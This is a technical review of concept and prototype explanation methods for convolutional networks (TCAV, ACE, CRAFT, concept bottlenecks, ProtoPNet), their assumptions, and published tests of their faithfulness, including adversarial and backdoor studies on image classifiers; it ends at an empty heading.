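# Concept and prototype explanations beyond convolutional networks: graphs, diffusion models and transformers

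## What are concept and prototype explanations, and what do they assume about a convolutional network?

Concept and prototype explanations are two ways of describing why a neural network reached a decision. A concept explanation names a property that a person can recognise, for example that the network classified an animal as a zebra partly because of its stripes. A prototype explanation cites a resemblance, for example that the network classified a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like the head in a certain training photograph. Both are alternatives to the heatmap, an older kind of explanation that colours the pixels that most influenced a decision. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object in *CRAFT* that a heatmap shows where the decisive pixels are but not which visual feature there affected the decision.

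Some of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that an analyst extracts them from a trained network. Others are built-in, meaning that the network computes its answer using the concepts or prototypes. This difference affects faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network used to reach its answer. A post-hoc method can pick up a pattern that is present in the network but plays no part in the decision. A built-in explanation has an advantage in faithfulness because the prediction comes from the same scores that the user sees, though those scores may not mean what their labels suggest.

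Researchers developed the best-known concept and prototype methods on convolutional image classifiers between 2017 and 2022. The methods' formulas depend on the architecture of these classifiers, some of them heavily.

### From image to class score

An image enters a convolutional network as a block of numbers, height by width by three colour channels. A convolutional layer slides small filters across this block. At every position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its learned weights and adds up the products, which gives a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Most networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and reduce the resolution every few layers. After many layers, a 224 × 224 pixel image has typically become a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each with a feature vector, which is a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers.

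Two simple operations turn the grid into a decision. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the $k$-th number in the feature vector of cell $(x,y)$. Global average pooling takes the mean over all $N$ cells, and a linear layer weights the means and adds them up to a score for each class $c$:

$$F_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c=\sum_k w_k^c F_k .$$

A final function, the softmax, converts the scores (also called logits) into probabilities. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that both operations are linear, so that the two sums can change places:

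$$S_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

(They leave out the factor $1/N$, which only rescales the score; *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) includes it.) The class score is therefore exactly a sum of contributions from the cells. Enlarging the map $M_c$ to the size of the picture gives a heatmap called the class activation map.

The arithmetic is exact down to the level of the cell. Going from the cell to the pixels requires a further assumption, that a cell in the upper right of the grid describes the upper right of the picture. The justification is the receptive field, the part of the input that can affect a given unit through the filters. In a deep network, however, the receptive field of a last-layer cell can span most or all of the picture, far more than the 32 × 32 pixels directly under one cell of a 7 × 7 grid. *Understanding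 the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) partly supports the assumption. It shows that influence falls off from the centre of the receptive field roughly like a bell curve, because central pixels reach the unit along many paths and peripheral pixels along few. With $n$ stacked layers, the region of real influence grows like $\sqrt{n}$, while the theoretical field grows like $n$. A cell in a convolutional network therefore tends to describe mostly the pixels beneath it, but this is not guaranteed.

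### Testing a concept that the analyst chooses

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The analyst defines a concept by example. For "striped", she collects photographs of striped things (some of the paper's experiments used only 30 images) and a second set of random photographs. She runs both sets through the trained network up to some layer $l$ and records the activations $f_l(x)$, flattened into one vector per image. Then she trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side.

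Next she checks whether this direction matters for a class. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, from layer $l$ up to the score of class $k$. The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for one image $x$, is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l .$$

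If it is positive, a small push toward "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of the images $X_k$ of class $k$ for which this holds:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

Only the sign of the derivative counts, so a concept that slightly raises the zebra score in every photograph gets 1, while one that raises it a lot in half of them and lowers it slightly in the rest gets 0.5.

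Even an arbitrary set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ reliably from 0.5. For closely related concepts, such as brown and black hair, they train the classifier on one concept against the other, because vectors trained separately would point in much the same direction.

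Flattening turns a layer of 7 × 7 cells with 512 channels into a vector of 25,088 numbers, in which each number always belongs to the same channel at the same place in the picture. The method assumes that every input fills the same slots in the same order.

### Discovering concepts in the activations

TCAV can only test concepts that a person has chosen. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts automatically. ACE takes a set of images of one class (50 were enough in the paper's experiments) and divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar colour and texture. The largest segments are meant to capture whole objects, and the smallest are meant to capture textures. ACE stretches each segment to the network's input size and records the network's activations at a late layer. It then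 groups the segments by their activations using k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of clusters around their averages. ACE discards segments far from any cluster centre, treats each remaining cluster as a concept, and ranks the concepts by their TCAV scores.

For police vans, the important clusters included the tyre and the police logo. For basketball, the top concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images of that class and found a jersey in 48 of them. A list of concepts drawn up in advance would probably have left out the jerseys.

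ACE uses distance between activations to measure visual similarity. This assumption rests on an earlier empirical finding about convolutional networks trained on large image collections, so it may not hold elsewhere. ACE's settings are also a matter of judgement. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, keeps the three levels of fineness but uses an earlier layer and groups the segments into ten clusters by default.

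Fel and colleagues had two more complaints about ACE. Each segment can belong to only one cluster, and because a segment has an irregular outline, ACE must fill the space around it with an artificial colour, which the network may react to. Their own method, CRAFT, uses plain rectangular crops, which modern networks have already met in training, and lets every crop contain several concepts at once. Split the network into a lower part $g$, from image to activations, and an upper part $h$, from activations to class scores. Run $n$ crops from images that the network assigns to the class through $g$, and average each result over the grid. Stacked as rows, the averaged activations form a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. CRAFT then looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries whose product comes close to $A$:

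$$(U,W)=\underset{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}{\arg\min}\;\tfrac12\,\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2 .$$

Each of the $r$ columns of $W$ is a concept, a direction in activation space, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Suppose that "engine" has the direction (2, 1, 0) and "saw blade" the direction (0, 1, 3). A crop of a chain saw with activations (2, 2, 3) is then one part engine plus one part saw blade. Because the entries of $W$ and $U$ cannot be negative, no concept can cancel part of another, so the decomposition can be read as a list of parts. For a new image $x$, CRAFT holds $W$ fixed and solves for the non-negative coefficients $u$ that best reconstruct $g(x)$.

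The formula requires non-negative activations, $g(x)\ge 0$. Fel and colleagues state this as an assumption, which any network with ReLU satisfies. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which restates the method in a study of large vision models, keeps the same condition.

Three additions complete the method. If a concept looks muddled, the analyst takes the 10% of crops that express it most strongly and factorises them again at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged the sub-concepts. To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the concept coefficients by random numbers $M_1,\dots,M_r$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs them through $h$ to obtain an output $Y$. The total Sobol index of concept $i$,

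$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathbb{V}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathbb{V}(Y)},$$

is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when all the other concepts ($M_{\sim i}$) stay fixed and only concept $i$ varies. Unlike TCAV's derivative, it covers large changes and interactions between concepts. The last addition traces a coefficient back through the factorisation to the pixels and produces a heatmap for each concept. One of the paper's examples is a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a network labelled "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, the latter presumably learned from people clearing snow. An ordinary heatmap of the same picture gave no hint of either.

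Averaging over the grid discards position. An earlier factorisation method skipped this step, and Fel and colleagues point out that it treated grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top as two different concepts. Sparse autoencoders, which dominate more recent work on transformers, belong to the same family as CRAFT but use a much larger dictionary of directions.

### Routing the prediction through named concepts

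*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds the concepts into the network. A first part $g$ maps the image $x$ to a list of $k$ concept scores $\hat c = g(x)$, and a second part $f$ maps only those scores to the prediction $\hat y = f(g(x))$. In the paper's bird classifier, $g$ is a convolutional network with 112 outputs for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and $f$ is a single linear layer that predicts one of 200 species. Converting an ordinary network only requires resizing one layer to $k$ units and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept.

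Training thus involves two losses. The task loss $L_Y$ penalises wrong labels, and the concept losses $L_{C_j}$ penalise wrong concept scores. The joint version of the model minimises their weighted sum over the training examples:

$$\min_{f,g}\;\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big].$$

When $\lambda$ is near zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose middle units need not represent any concept. When $\lambda$ is very large, it approaches the sequential version, which trains $g$ on the concepts alone, freezes it, and then trains $f$ on the predicted scores. In the independent version, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted scores only at test time. Joint training lets the concept scores shift toward whatever helps predict the final label, a problem that later work calls concept leakage.

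The design lets users intervene on individual concepts. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" in an x-ray is an artefact, she can overwrite that score and the prediction changes. For binary attributes, the jointly and sequentially trained models hold unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so Koh and colleagues set the score to the 5th percentile of its training values if the attribute is absent and to the 95th if it is present. The overwritten score affects the prediction only because no other path leads from the image to the label. Adding such a path would make up for concepts missing from the list, but editing one concept would no longer have a clean effect.

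Training requires a value for every concept in every image. The bird labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority label for each species. If more than half of the crow images were labelled "black wings", every crow image received that label, even if the wings were hidden.

### ProtoPNet and the comparison with training images

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the prototype counterpart, ProtoPNet. Instead of pooling the grid of feature vectors, the network compares every cell with a set of learned prototypes $p_j$, each a vector of the same length as a cell's. For the bird data the grid has 7 × 7 cells and every species owns ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in all. The similarity between the image and prototype $p_j$ depends on the closest cell:

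$$s_j=\max_{z\,\in\,\text{cells}}\;\log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when a cell matches exactly. Before the maximum, the scores form a similarity map over the grid, and enlarging this map to image size shows where the prototype "found" its match. A linear layer without a bias term then gives the class score, $S_k=\sum_j w_{k,j}\,s_j$. At the start of training Chen and colleagues set its weights to 1 between a prototype and its own class and to −0.5 between a prototype and every other class.

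This invented example of the arithmetic uses a grid of four cells, two species with two prototypes each, and $\epsilon = 0.0001$. The middle columns of the table give the squared distance from each cell to each prototype.

| Prototype | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Similarity $s_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, head | 1.00 | **0.02** | 2.00 | 1.50 | 3.927 |
| Sparrow, wing | 0.90 | 1.20 | **0.10** | 0.60 | 2.397 |
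| Woodpecker, head | 1.80 | **0.30** | 2.20 | 1.60 | 1.466 |
| Woodpecker, wing | 1.40 | 1.70 | **1.00** | 1.30 | 0.693 |

For the sparrow head, the four distances become a similarity map of 0.69, 3.93, 0.41 and 0.51, and the maximum, log(1.02 / 0.0201) = 3.927, comes from the top right. The sparrow score is 3.927 + 2.397 − 0.5 × (1.466 + 0.693) = 5.24, and the woodpecker score is 1.466 + 0.693 − 0.5 × (3.927 + 2.397) = −1.00. The softmax turns the gap of 6.24 into a probability of 99.8% for the sparrow. Because of the logarithm, similarity rises most steeply when a patch is nearly identical to the prototype. Halving the squared distance from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.68, while halving it from 2 to 1 adds only 0.29. These numbers are realistic, since in the paper's illustration a sparrow photograph scores 3.954 against the head of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

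Training has three stages. In the first, Chen and colleagues freeze the last layer and adjust the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The quantity they minimise is the usual classification loss plus $\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sep}$, where, for $n$ training images with labels $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\;\min_{j:\,p_j\in P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z}\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2^2,\qquad
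\mathrm{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i}\;\min_{j:\,p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z}\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes belonging to the image's own class, and $z$ runs over the cells of the image. The cluster loss pulls at least one cell of every image toward some prototype of the right class. The sparrow image above contributes 0.02 to this loss. The separation loss pushes all cells away from the prototypes of other classes. The same image contributes −0.30, which training could lower by moving the woodpecker-head prototype further away. Without the separation loss, a prototype for "a patch of sky" could match images of any species.

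The second stage is projection. Each prototype moves to the nearest feature vector of any real training image of its class:

$$p_j\leftarrow\underset{z\in Z_j}{\arg\min}\,\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2 ,$$

where $Z_j$ contains every cell of every training image of that class. From then on a prototype is literally the code of one cell in one photograph, and the network's designers can show that photograph. To find the part to display, they enlarge the similarity map on it and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values. The third stage freezes everything else and readjusts the last layer, with a penalty that drives the negative weights toward zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "a sparrow because not a woodpecker". In the invented case this would leave scores of 6.32 and 2.16, and a probability of 98.5%.

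Moving the prototypes could make the classifier less accurate. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the top two class scores differ by at least $2\Delta_{\max}$, where $\Delta_{\max}=m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$ for $m'$ prototypes per class and some $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The bound is loose because the product inside the logarithm always exceeds 2, so with ten prototypes per class the required gap is more than 13.8. The theorem covers only confident predictions, so one has to check accuracy on the rest after projection.

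*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of ProtoPNet's many successors, lists three reasons researchers regard the design as inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are properties of the architecture, but the third depends on the convolutional layers beneath, which are as opaque as in any other network. Those layers alone determine what counts as close to a prototype, and whether a person would see the same resemblance has to be tested.

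### What the methods take for granted

Put together, the formulas rely on four properties of a convolutional image classifier.

1. **A grid cell describes the image region under it.** ProtoPNet depends on this most, because the rectangle that it draws on a photograph is the whole content of the explanation. The discovery steps of ACE and CRAFT avoid the problem by feeding the network actual pieces of images.
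2. **Activations are non-negative.** CRAFT's factorisation is undefined in spirit, if not in code, once a concept can be present to a negative degree. ProtoPNet's features lie between 0 and 1, since its last convolutional layer ends in a sigmoid function, but a distance works for vectors of any sign. TCAV is indifferent too.
3. **Inputs have a fixed layout.** TCAV flattens a layer into numbered slots, ACE and CRAFT resize pieces of an image to a standard square, and ProtoPNet stretches a 7 × 7 map over the picture. All of this supposes a rectangle of known size in which "top right" means something.
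4. **One pass yields one class label.** TCAV differentiates a class score, ACE and CRAFT collect the images of one class, ProtoPNet assigns prototypes to classes, and the concept bottleneck ends in a label $y$.

The concept bottleneck model assumes the least about the network. Its formula doesn't involve a grid or a sign, and $g$ can be any network, as long as there is a target to predict and the concepts are labelled. It should therefore be the easiest to adapt to other architectures, while ProtoPNet should need the most changes.

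### Transformers, graph networks and diffusion models

A transformer replaces the sliding filters with self-attention. In the vision transformer of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the image becomes a sequence of square patches, for example 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels for a picture 224 pixels wide. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds a learned code for its position. In every layer each token produces a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and its update is a weighted average of all the values, with weights

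$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\big(qk^{\top}/\sqrt{D_h}\big),$$

where $D_h$ is the length of a query. Several such operations, or heads, run in parallel, and a small network then processes each token on its own. Any patch can thus influence any other from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far the heads reach and found some that attend to most of the image already in the lowest layers, alongside others that stay local. This breaks the link between a cell and the region under it: after a few layers, the token that began as the bird's head may carry information from the wing or the background. The class score, moreover, usually comes from an extra class token that stands for no region at all, so the neat sum over cells disappears. Non-negativity goes as well. The network uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that lets small negative values through, and each layer adds its output,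 of either sign, to what was there before.

Transformer language models apply the same operations to pieces of text, called tokens. The assumption of a fixed layout fails here too, because sentences differ in length and a word's position is a poor guide to its role. When a model generates text, each pass produces a probability for every possible next token rather than a single class label, and the model needs one pass for each token in its answer.

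Graph neural networks work on nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme. Every node $v$ holds a vector $h_v$. In each round it collects messages from its neighbours $N(v)$ and updates itself, and after $T$ rounds a readout function $R$ combines all the nodes into a prediction:

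$$h_v^{(t+1)}=U_t\Big(h_v^{(t)},\;\sum_{u\in N(v)} M_t\big(h_v^{(t)},h_u^{(t)},e_{uv}\big)\Big),\qquad \hat y=R\big(\{h_v^{(T)}\}\big),$$

where $e_{uv}$ describes the edge between $v$ and its neighbour $u$, $M_t$ computes a message, $U_t$ performs the update, and all three functions are learned. The sum may equally be a mean or a maximum, as *The Evolution of Machine Learning Potentials for Molecules, Reactions and Materials* (2025) notes in its more general version of the formula; what matters is that the order of the neighbours makes no difference, and Gilmer and colleagues require the same of the readout. The fixed layout is what breaks here. Molecules differ in size, their atoms have no first or last, and there is no rectangle to crop, stretch or overlay with a heatmap. A part of a graph is a subgraph, and cutting one out means severing bonds. Locality survives in a weaker form, since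 after $T$ rounds a node's vector depends only on nodes within $T$ steps. On small molecules that is not much of a limit: in a chain of nine atoms, four rounds bring the middle atom information from both ends. The requirement of a single label, on the other hand, causes no trouble when the task is to classify whole graphs.

Diffusion models generate data instead of classifying it. Turner, Diaconu and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*, list images, video, proteins and weather forecasts among their uses. The version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made practical for images starts from a training image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\eta$,

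$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta ,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises from 1 to 1,000. A network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise $\eta$. To generate a picture, the process starts from pure noise, subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats this denoising step until it reaches $t=0$. The same network, with the same weights, runs 1,000 times.

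Each pass in this process outputs an array of predicted noise with the shape of the image rather than a class label, so TCAV has no class score to differentiate and ProtoPNet has no class to which it could assign a prototype. A concept's direction can also depend on the step, since a direction that means "smile" at one step may mean nothing at another, when the image is still mostly noise. The grid is partly preserved, because Ho and colleagues use a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and enlarges it again. But they insert self-attention where the grid measures 16 × 16, and those layers let any cell use information from the whole image, as in a transformer.

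## How well do they work on convolutional networks, and how is that measured?

Tests published since 2021 have found faults in both prototype classifiers and concept bottlenecks on convolutional networks. A fault in a transformer version of ProtoPNet therefore indicates a problem with the move to transformers only if the convolutional original does better.

### Scoring an explanation

Chen and colleagues supported ProtoPNet partly with examples. The image patches closest to a prototype generally showed the same recognisable feature, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Later researchers devised scores to test such claims.

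*Consistency* is the percentage of prototypes that highlight the same body part in different images. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) computes it on photographs in which annotators have marked the beak, the wings and other parts. For each photograph, the evaluator lists the marked parts that fall inside the region a prototype highlights. If that region contains the beak in nine of ten sparrow photographs, the prototype counts as consistent at a threshold of 80%. *Stability*, from the same benchmark, is the percentage of prototypes that highlight the same part before and after the evaluator adds noise to the image. Both scores measure only where the highlighted region falls, so a prototype can pass both tests even if pixels elsewhere in the picture produced the similarity.

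*Distinctiveness* is how much prototypes differ from one another. It is low if, for example, all ten prototypes for a species show the same head. Researchers compute it in several ways, such as from the distances between prototype vectors or the overlap of the highlighted regions.

Three further measures concern faithfulness. In a *deletion* test, the evaluator removes the pixels or concepts that an explanation ranks highest, one portion after another, and records the class score. A faithful ranking makes the score collapse early, so a small area under the curve is good. An *insertion* test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the same items back in the same order, and here a large area is good. Both tests feed the network images unlike any in its training data, so part of the change may be a reaction to the damage. *Concept completeness* is the share of the network's performance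 that a set of concept scores can recover:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{A_{\text{concepts}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{network}}-A_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the accuracy of the best predictor that receives only the concept scores. If the network reaches 90%, guessing reaches 50% and the concepts alone reach 80%, completeness is 0.75.

*Simulatability*, finally, is a test with people: can they predict the model's answer, right or wrong, from its explanation?

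### Similarity that people do not see

A ProtoPNet explanation makes sense only if image patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested both directions on CUB-200-2011, the dataset of 200 bird species that Chen and colleagues had used.

For the first direction, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as the head. They then searched for noise $\delta$ that would move the match to a different set of cells, $S'$, away from the original cells $S$:

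$$\max_{\delta}\;\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{z\in S'} s(z)-\operatorname*{mean}_{z\in S} s(z)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 8/255 ,$$

where $s(z)$ is the prototype's similarity to cell $z$ of the altered image. The limit keeps every change to a pixel below what the eye notices. In one example, the prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had reached on the real head, and the predicted species was still correct. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the search on 200 photographs. It succeeded for 99.5% of them with ResNet-18 as the backbone (the pretrained network under the prototype layer) and for 93.0% with the deeper ResNet-34. The criterion was fairly lenient, since moving any one of the five strongest prototypes counted as a success.

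Deliberately designed noise can mislead most neural networks, so this result alone is not very surprising. Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment needed no attacker. They compressed the images of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, a change people hardly notice, and left the other 100 unchanged, as might happen when data come from two sources. When they gave the trained network an uncompressed photograph of a species from the compressed half, the similarity to its best prototype dropped sharply. Accuracy with ResNet-18 fell from 80.2% on test images compressed like the training images to 44.8% on the original ones. The network had partly learned to recognise compression, but its explanations still paired one bird part with another, and a user would have had no way to find out.

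### Evidence from outside the highlighted box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether a prototype's similarity score comes only from the pixels inside ProtoPNet's rectangle, as a user would naturally assume. For every test photograph $x$, they took the prototype $p$ with the highest similarity $g_p(x)$ and drew the smallest rectangle $b(x)$ around the top 10% of its similarity map. A 40-step adversarial search then changed only the pixels outside the rectangle to lower that similarity, giving an image $\bar x$. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the rectangle, the search would not lower it.

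Three measures record what it does achieve:

$$\mathrm{PLC}=1-\mathbb{E}\,\frac{|b(x)\cap b(\bar x)|}{|b(x)\cup b(\bar x)|},\qquad
\mathrm{PAC}=\mathbb{E}\,\frac{g_p(x)-g_p(\bar x)}{g_p(x)},\qquad
\mathrm{PRC}=\mathbb{E}\,\big[r(\bar x)-r(x)\big].$$

The location change (PLC) is zero if the rectangle does not move. The activation change (PAC) is the fraction of the similarity that disappears. For the rank change (PRC), $r$ is the number of prototypes of other species with a higher similarity than $p$. All three are ideally zero.

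Sacha and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with three successors. TesNet projects a cell's vector onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance, ProtoPool shares prototypes among classes, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The table gives their results on the birds with ResNet-34.

| Model | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
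|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |

An activation change of 23.7% would lower the sparrow-head similarity in the earlier worked example from 3.93 to 3.00, without changing any pixel in the rectangle. On average, 13.5 prototypes of wrong species overtook the original best match. The location change is smaller than it sounds, because sliding a rectangle sideways by about a seventh of its width is enough to give 24%, although the average may hide some long jumps.

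The likely cause is the receptive field. When Sacha and colleagues replaced ResNet-34 with VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field, ProtoPNet's activation change fell to 7.0% and its rank change to 1.2. How similarity is measured also seems to matter. TesNet remained robust after they removed the special loss terms from its training, so they attribute its good results to the projection. These results come from a deliberate attack rather than ordinary photographs, but they show that a convolutional network already allows some context leakage. Attention in a transformer can allow much more.

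### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, manipulated the prototypes instead of the image. Their main experiment used ProtoViT, a prototype classifier built on a vision transformer, and exploited the projection step that it shares with ProtoPNet. They trained ProtoViT on birds, replaced each prototype with the most similar patch from a collection of car photographs, and fine-tuned the model. Accuracy on the birds fell from 87.2% to 85.7% with one backbone, from 86.1% to 83.6% with another, and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. The model's bird classifications were now explained by resemblance to cars. In one case, the strongest evidence for a least auklet was the similarity between its eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4.

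The experiment removes an argument for prototypes by showing that a classifier can be accurate without meaningful ones. A final layer with some 2,000 similarity scores can tell the species apart almost as well when the reference pictures show the wrong kind of object. A whole car in an explanation would be obviously wrong, but small patches make it easy to find a resemblance after the fact. One car prototype responded to black wings and black car doors, which sounds like a sensible concept even though the classifier is meant to tell bird species apart.

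Baniecki and Biecek ran a separate attack on PIP-Net, a convolutional model that has no projection step and so no prototypes to swap. They trained it to change its diagnosis whenever a small pattern appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping its internal features close to those of the unmarked image so that the explanation would not point to the pattern. Across three convolutional backbones, the pattern changed 82% to 91% of the predictions for skin lesions and 75% to 84% of those for bone x-rays. Training the model this way lowered its accuracy by up to about five points. The attacker needs control over the training, but a user who checks the explanations for signs of tampering may find none.

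### Concept leakage

Concept bottlenecks have a different weakness, which is that a concept score can carry information about the class beyond whether the concept is present. In an invented example, a bottleneck has a single concept, "black wings", and must distinguish crows from blackbirds, which both have them. The true concept value is 1 for every bird, so it can't separate the species, but joint training rewards scores that do. Suppose the network learns to output 0.9 for crows and 0.7 for blackbirds. Both scores round to 1, so concept accuracy is perfect, and a final layer that splits them at 0.8 also predicts every species correctly. The explanation for a crow is then "crow, because of black wings", although the prediction depends on the exact score rather than on whether the wings are black. If a user confirms that a blackbird has black wings by setting its score to 1, the prediction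 changes to crow.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, illustrate the problem with a classifier of celebrity photographs whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the name helps to predict "male". To measure leakage, they sort the $k$ concepts from least to most correlated with the label. They then train one simple classifier on the first $\ell$ learned scores and another on the first $\ell$ true values, for every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, and compare their $F_1$ scores (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms and misses):

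$$\mathrm{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\big(F_1^{\text{learned}}(\ell)-F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\,0\big),\qquad Z=1-\frac1k\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell).$$

In the crow example, the learned score gives $F_1=1$ and the true value gives a lower $F$, so LEAK is $(1-F)/(1-F)=1$, the maximum.

To avoid labelling by hand, many recent bottlenecks take their concept labels from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data. Debole and colleagues tested four such designs against a bottleneck trained on expert labels, all with the same list of concepts. LaBo and LF-CBM use CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, which locates objects from a description. A simple baseline uses LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check whether each concept is present. Not all of the backbones were convolutional.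 In the table, "concepts" is a score for concept accuracy derived from the ROC curve (higher is better), and "leak" is the measure above (lower is better).

| Labels from | Shapes: concepts | Shapes: leak | Faces: concepts | Faces: leak | Birds: concepts | Birds: leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA (baseline) | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
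| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Expert labels gave the most accurate concepts on all three datasets, but less accurate concepts often did not hurt the predictions. On the synthetic shapes, LF-CBM reached an $F_1$ of 0.96 for the final label with a concept score of 0.31, so it mostly predicted the right label while stating the wrong concepts. Leakage did not follow the same ranking as concept accuracy, and on the birds the expert-labelled model leaked most. A low LEAK value does not guarantee good concepts, because LEAK is also zero when the learned scores carry less information than the true ones.

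The quality of the automatic labels depended heavily on the subject. Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall on the bird concepts. On the synthetic shapes, CLIP reached barely 30% on either measure, although Debole and colleagues rate it as the best of the three models there. They chose fairly small models to save computation, and larger or newer ones may well do better. Better labels would not remove leakage, though, because it also affected the expert-labelled bottleneck on every dataset.

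### What people can do with the explanations

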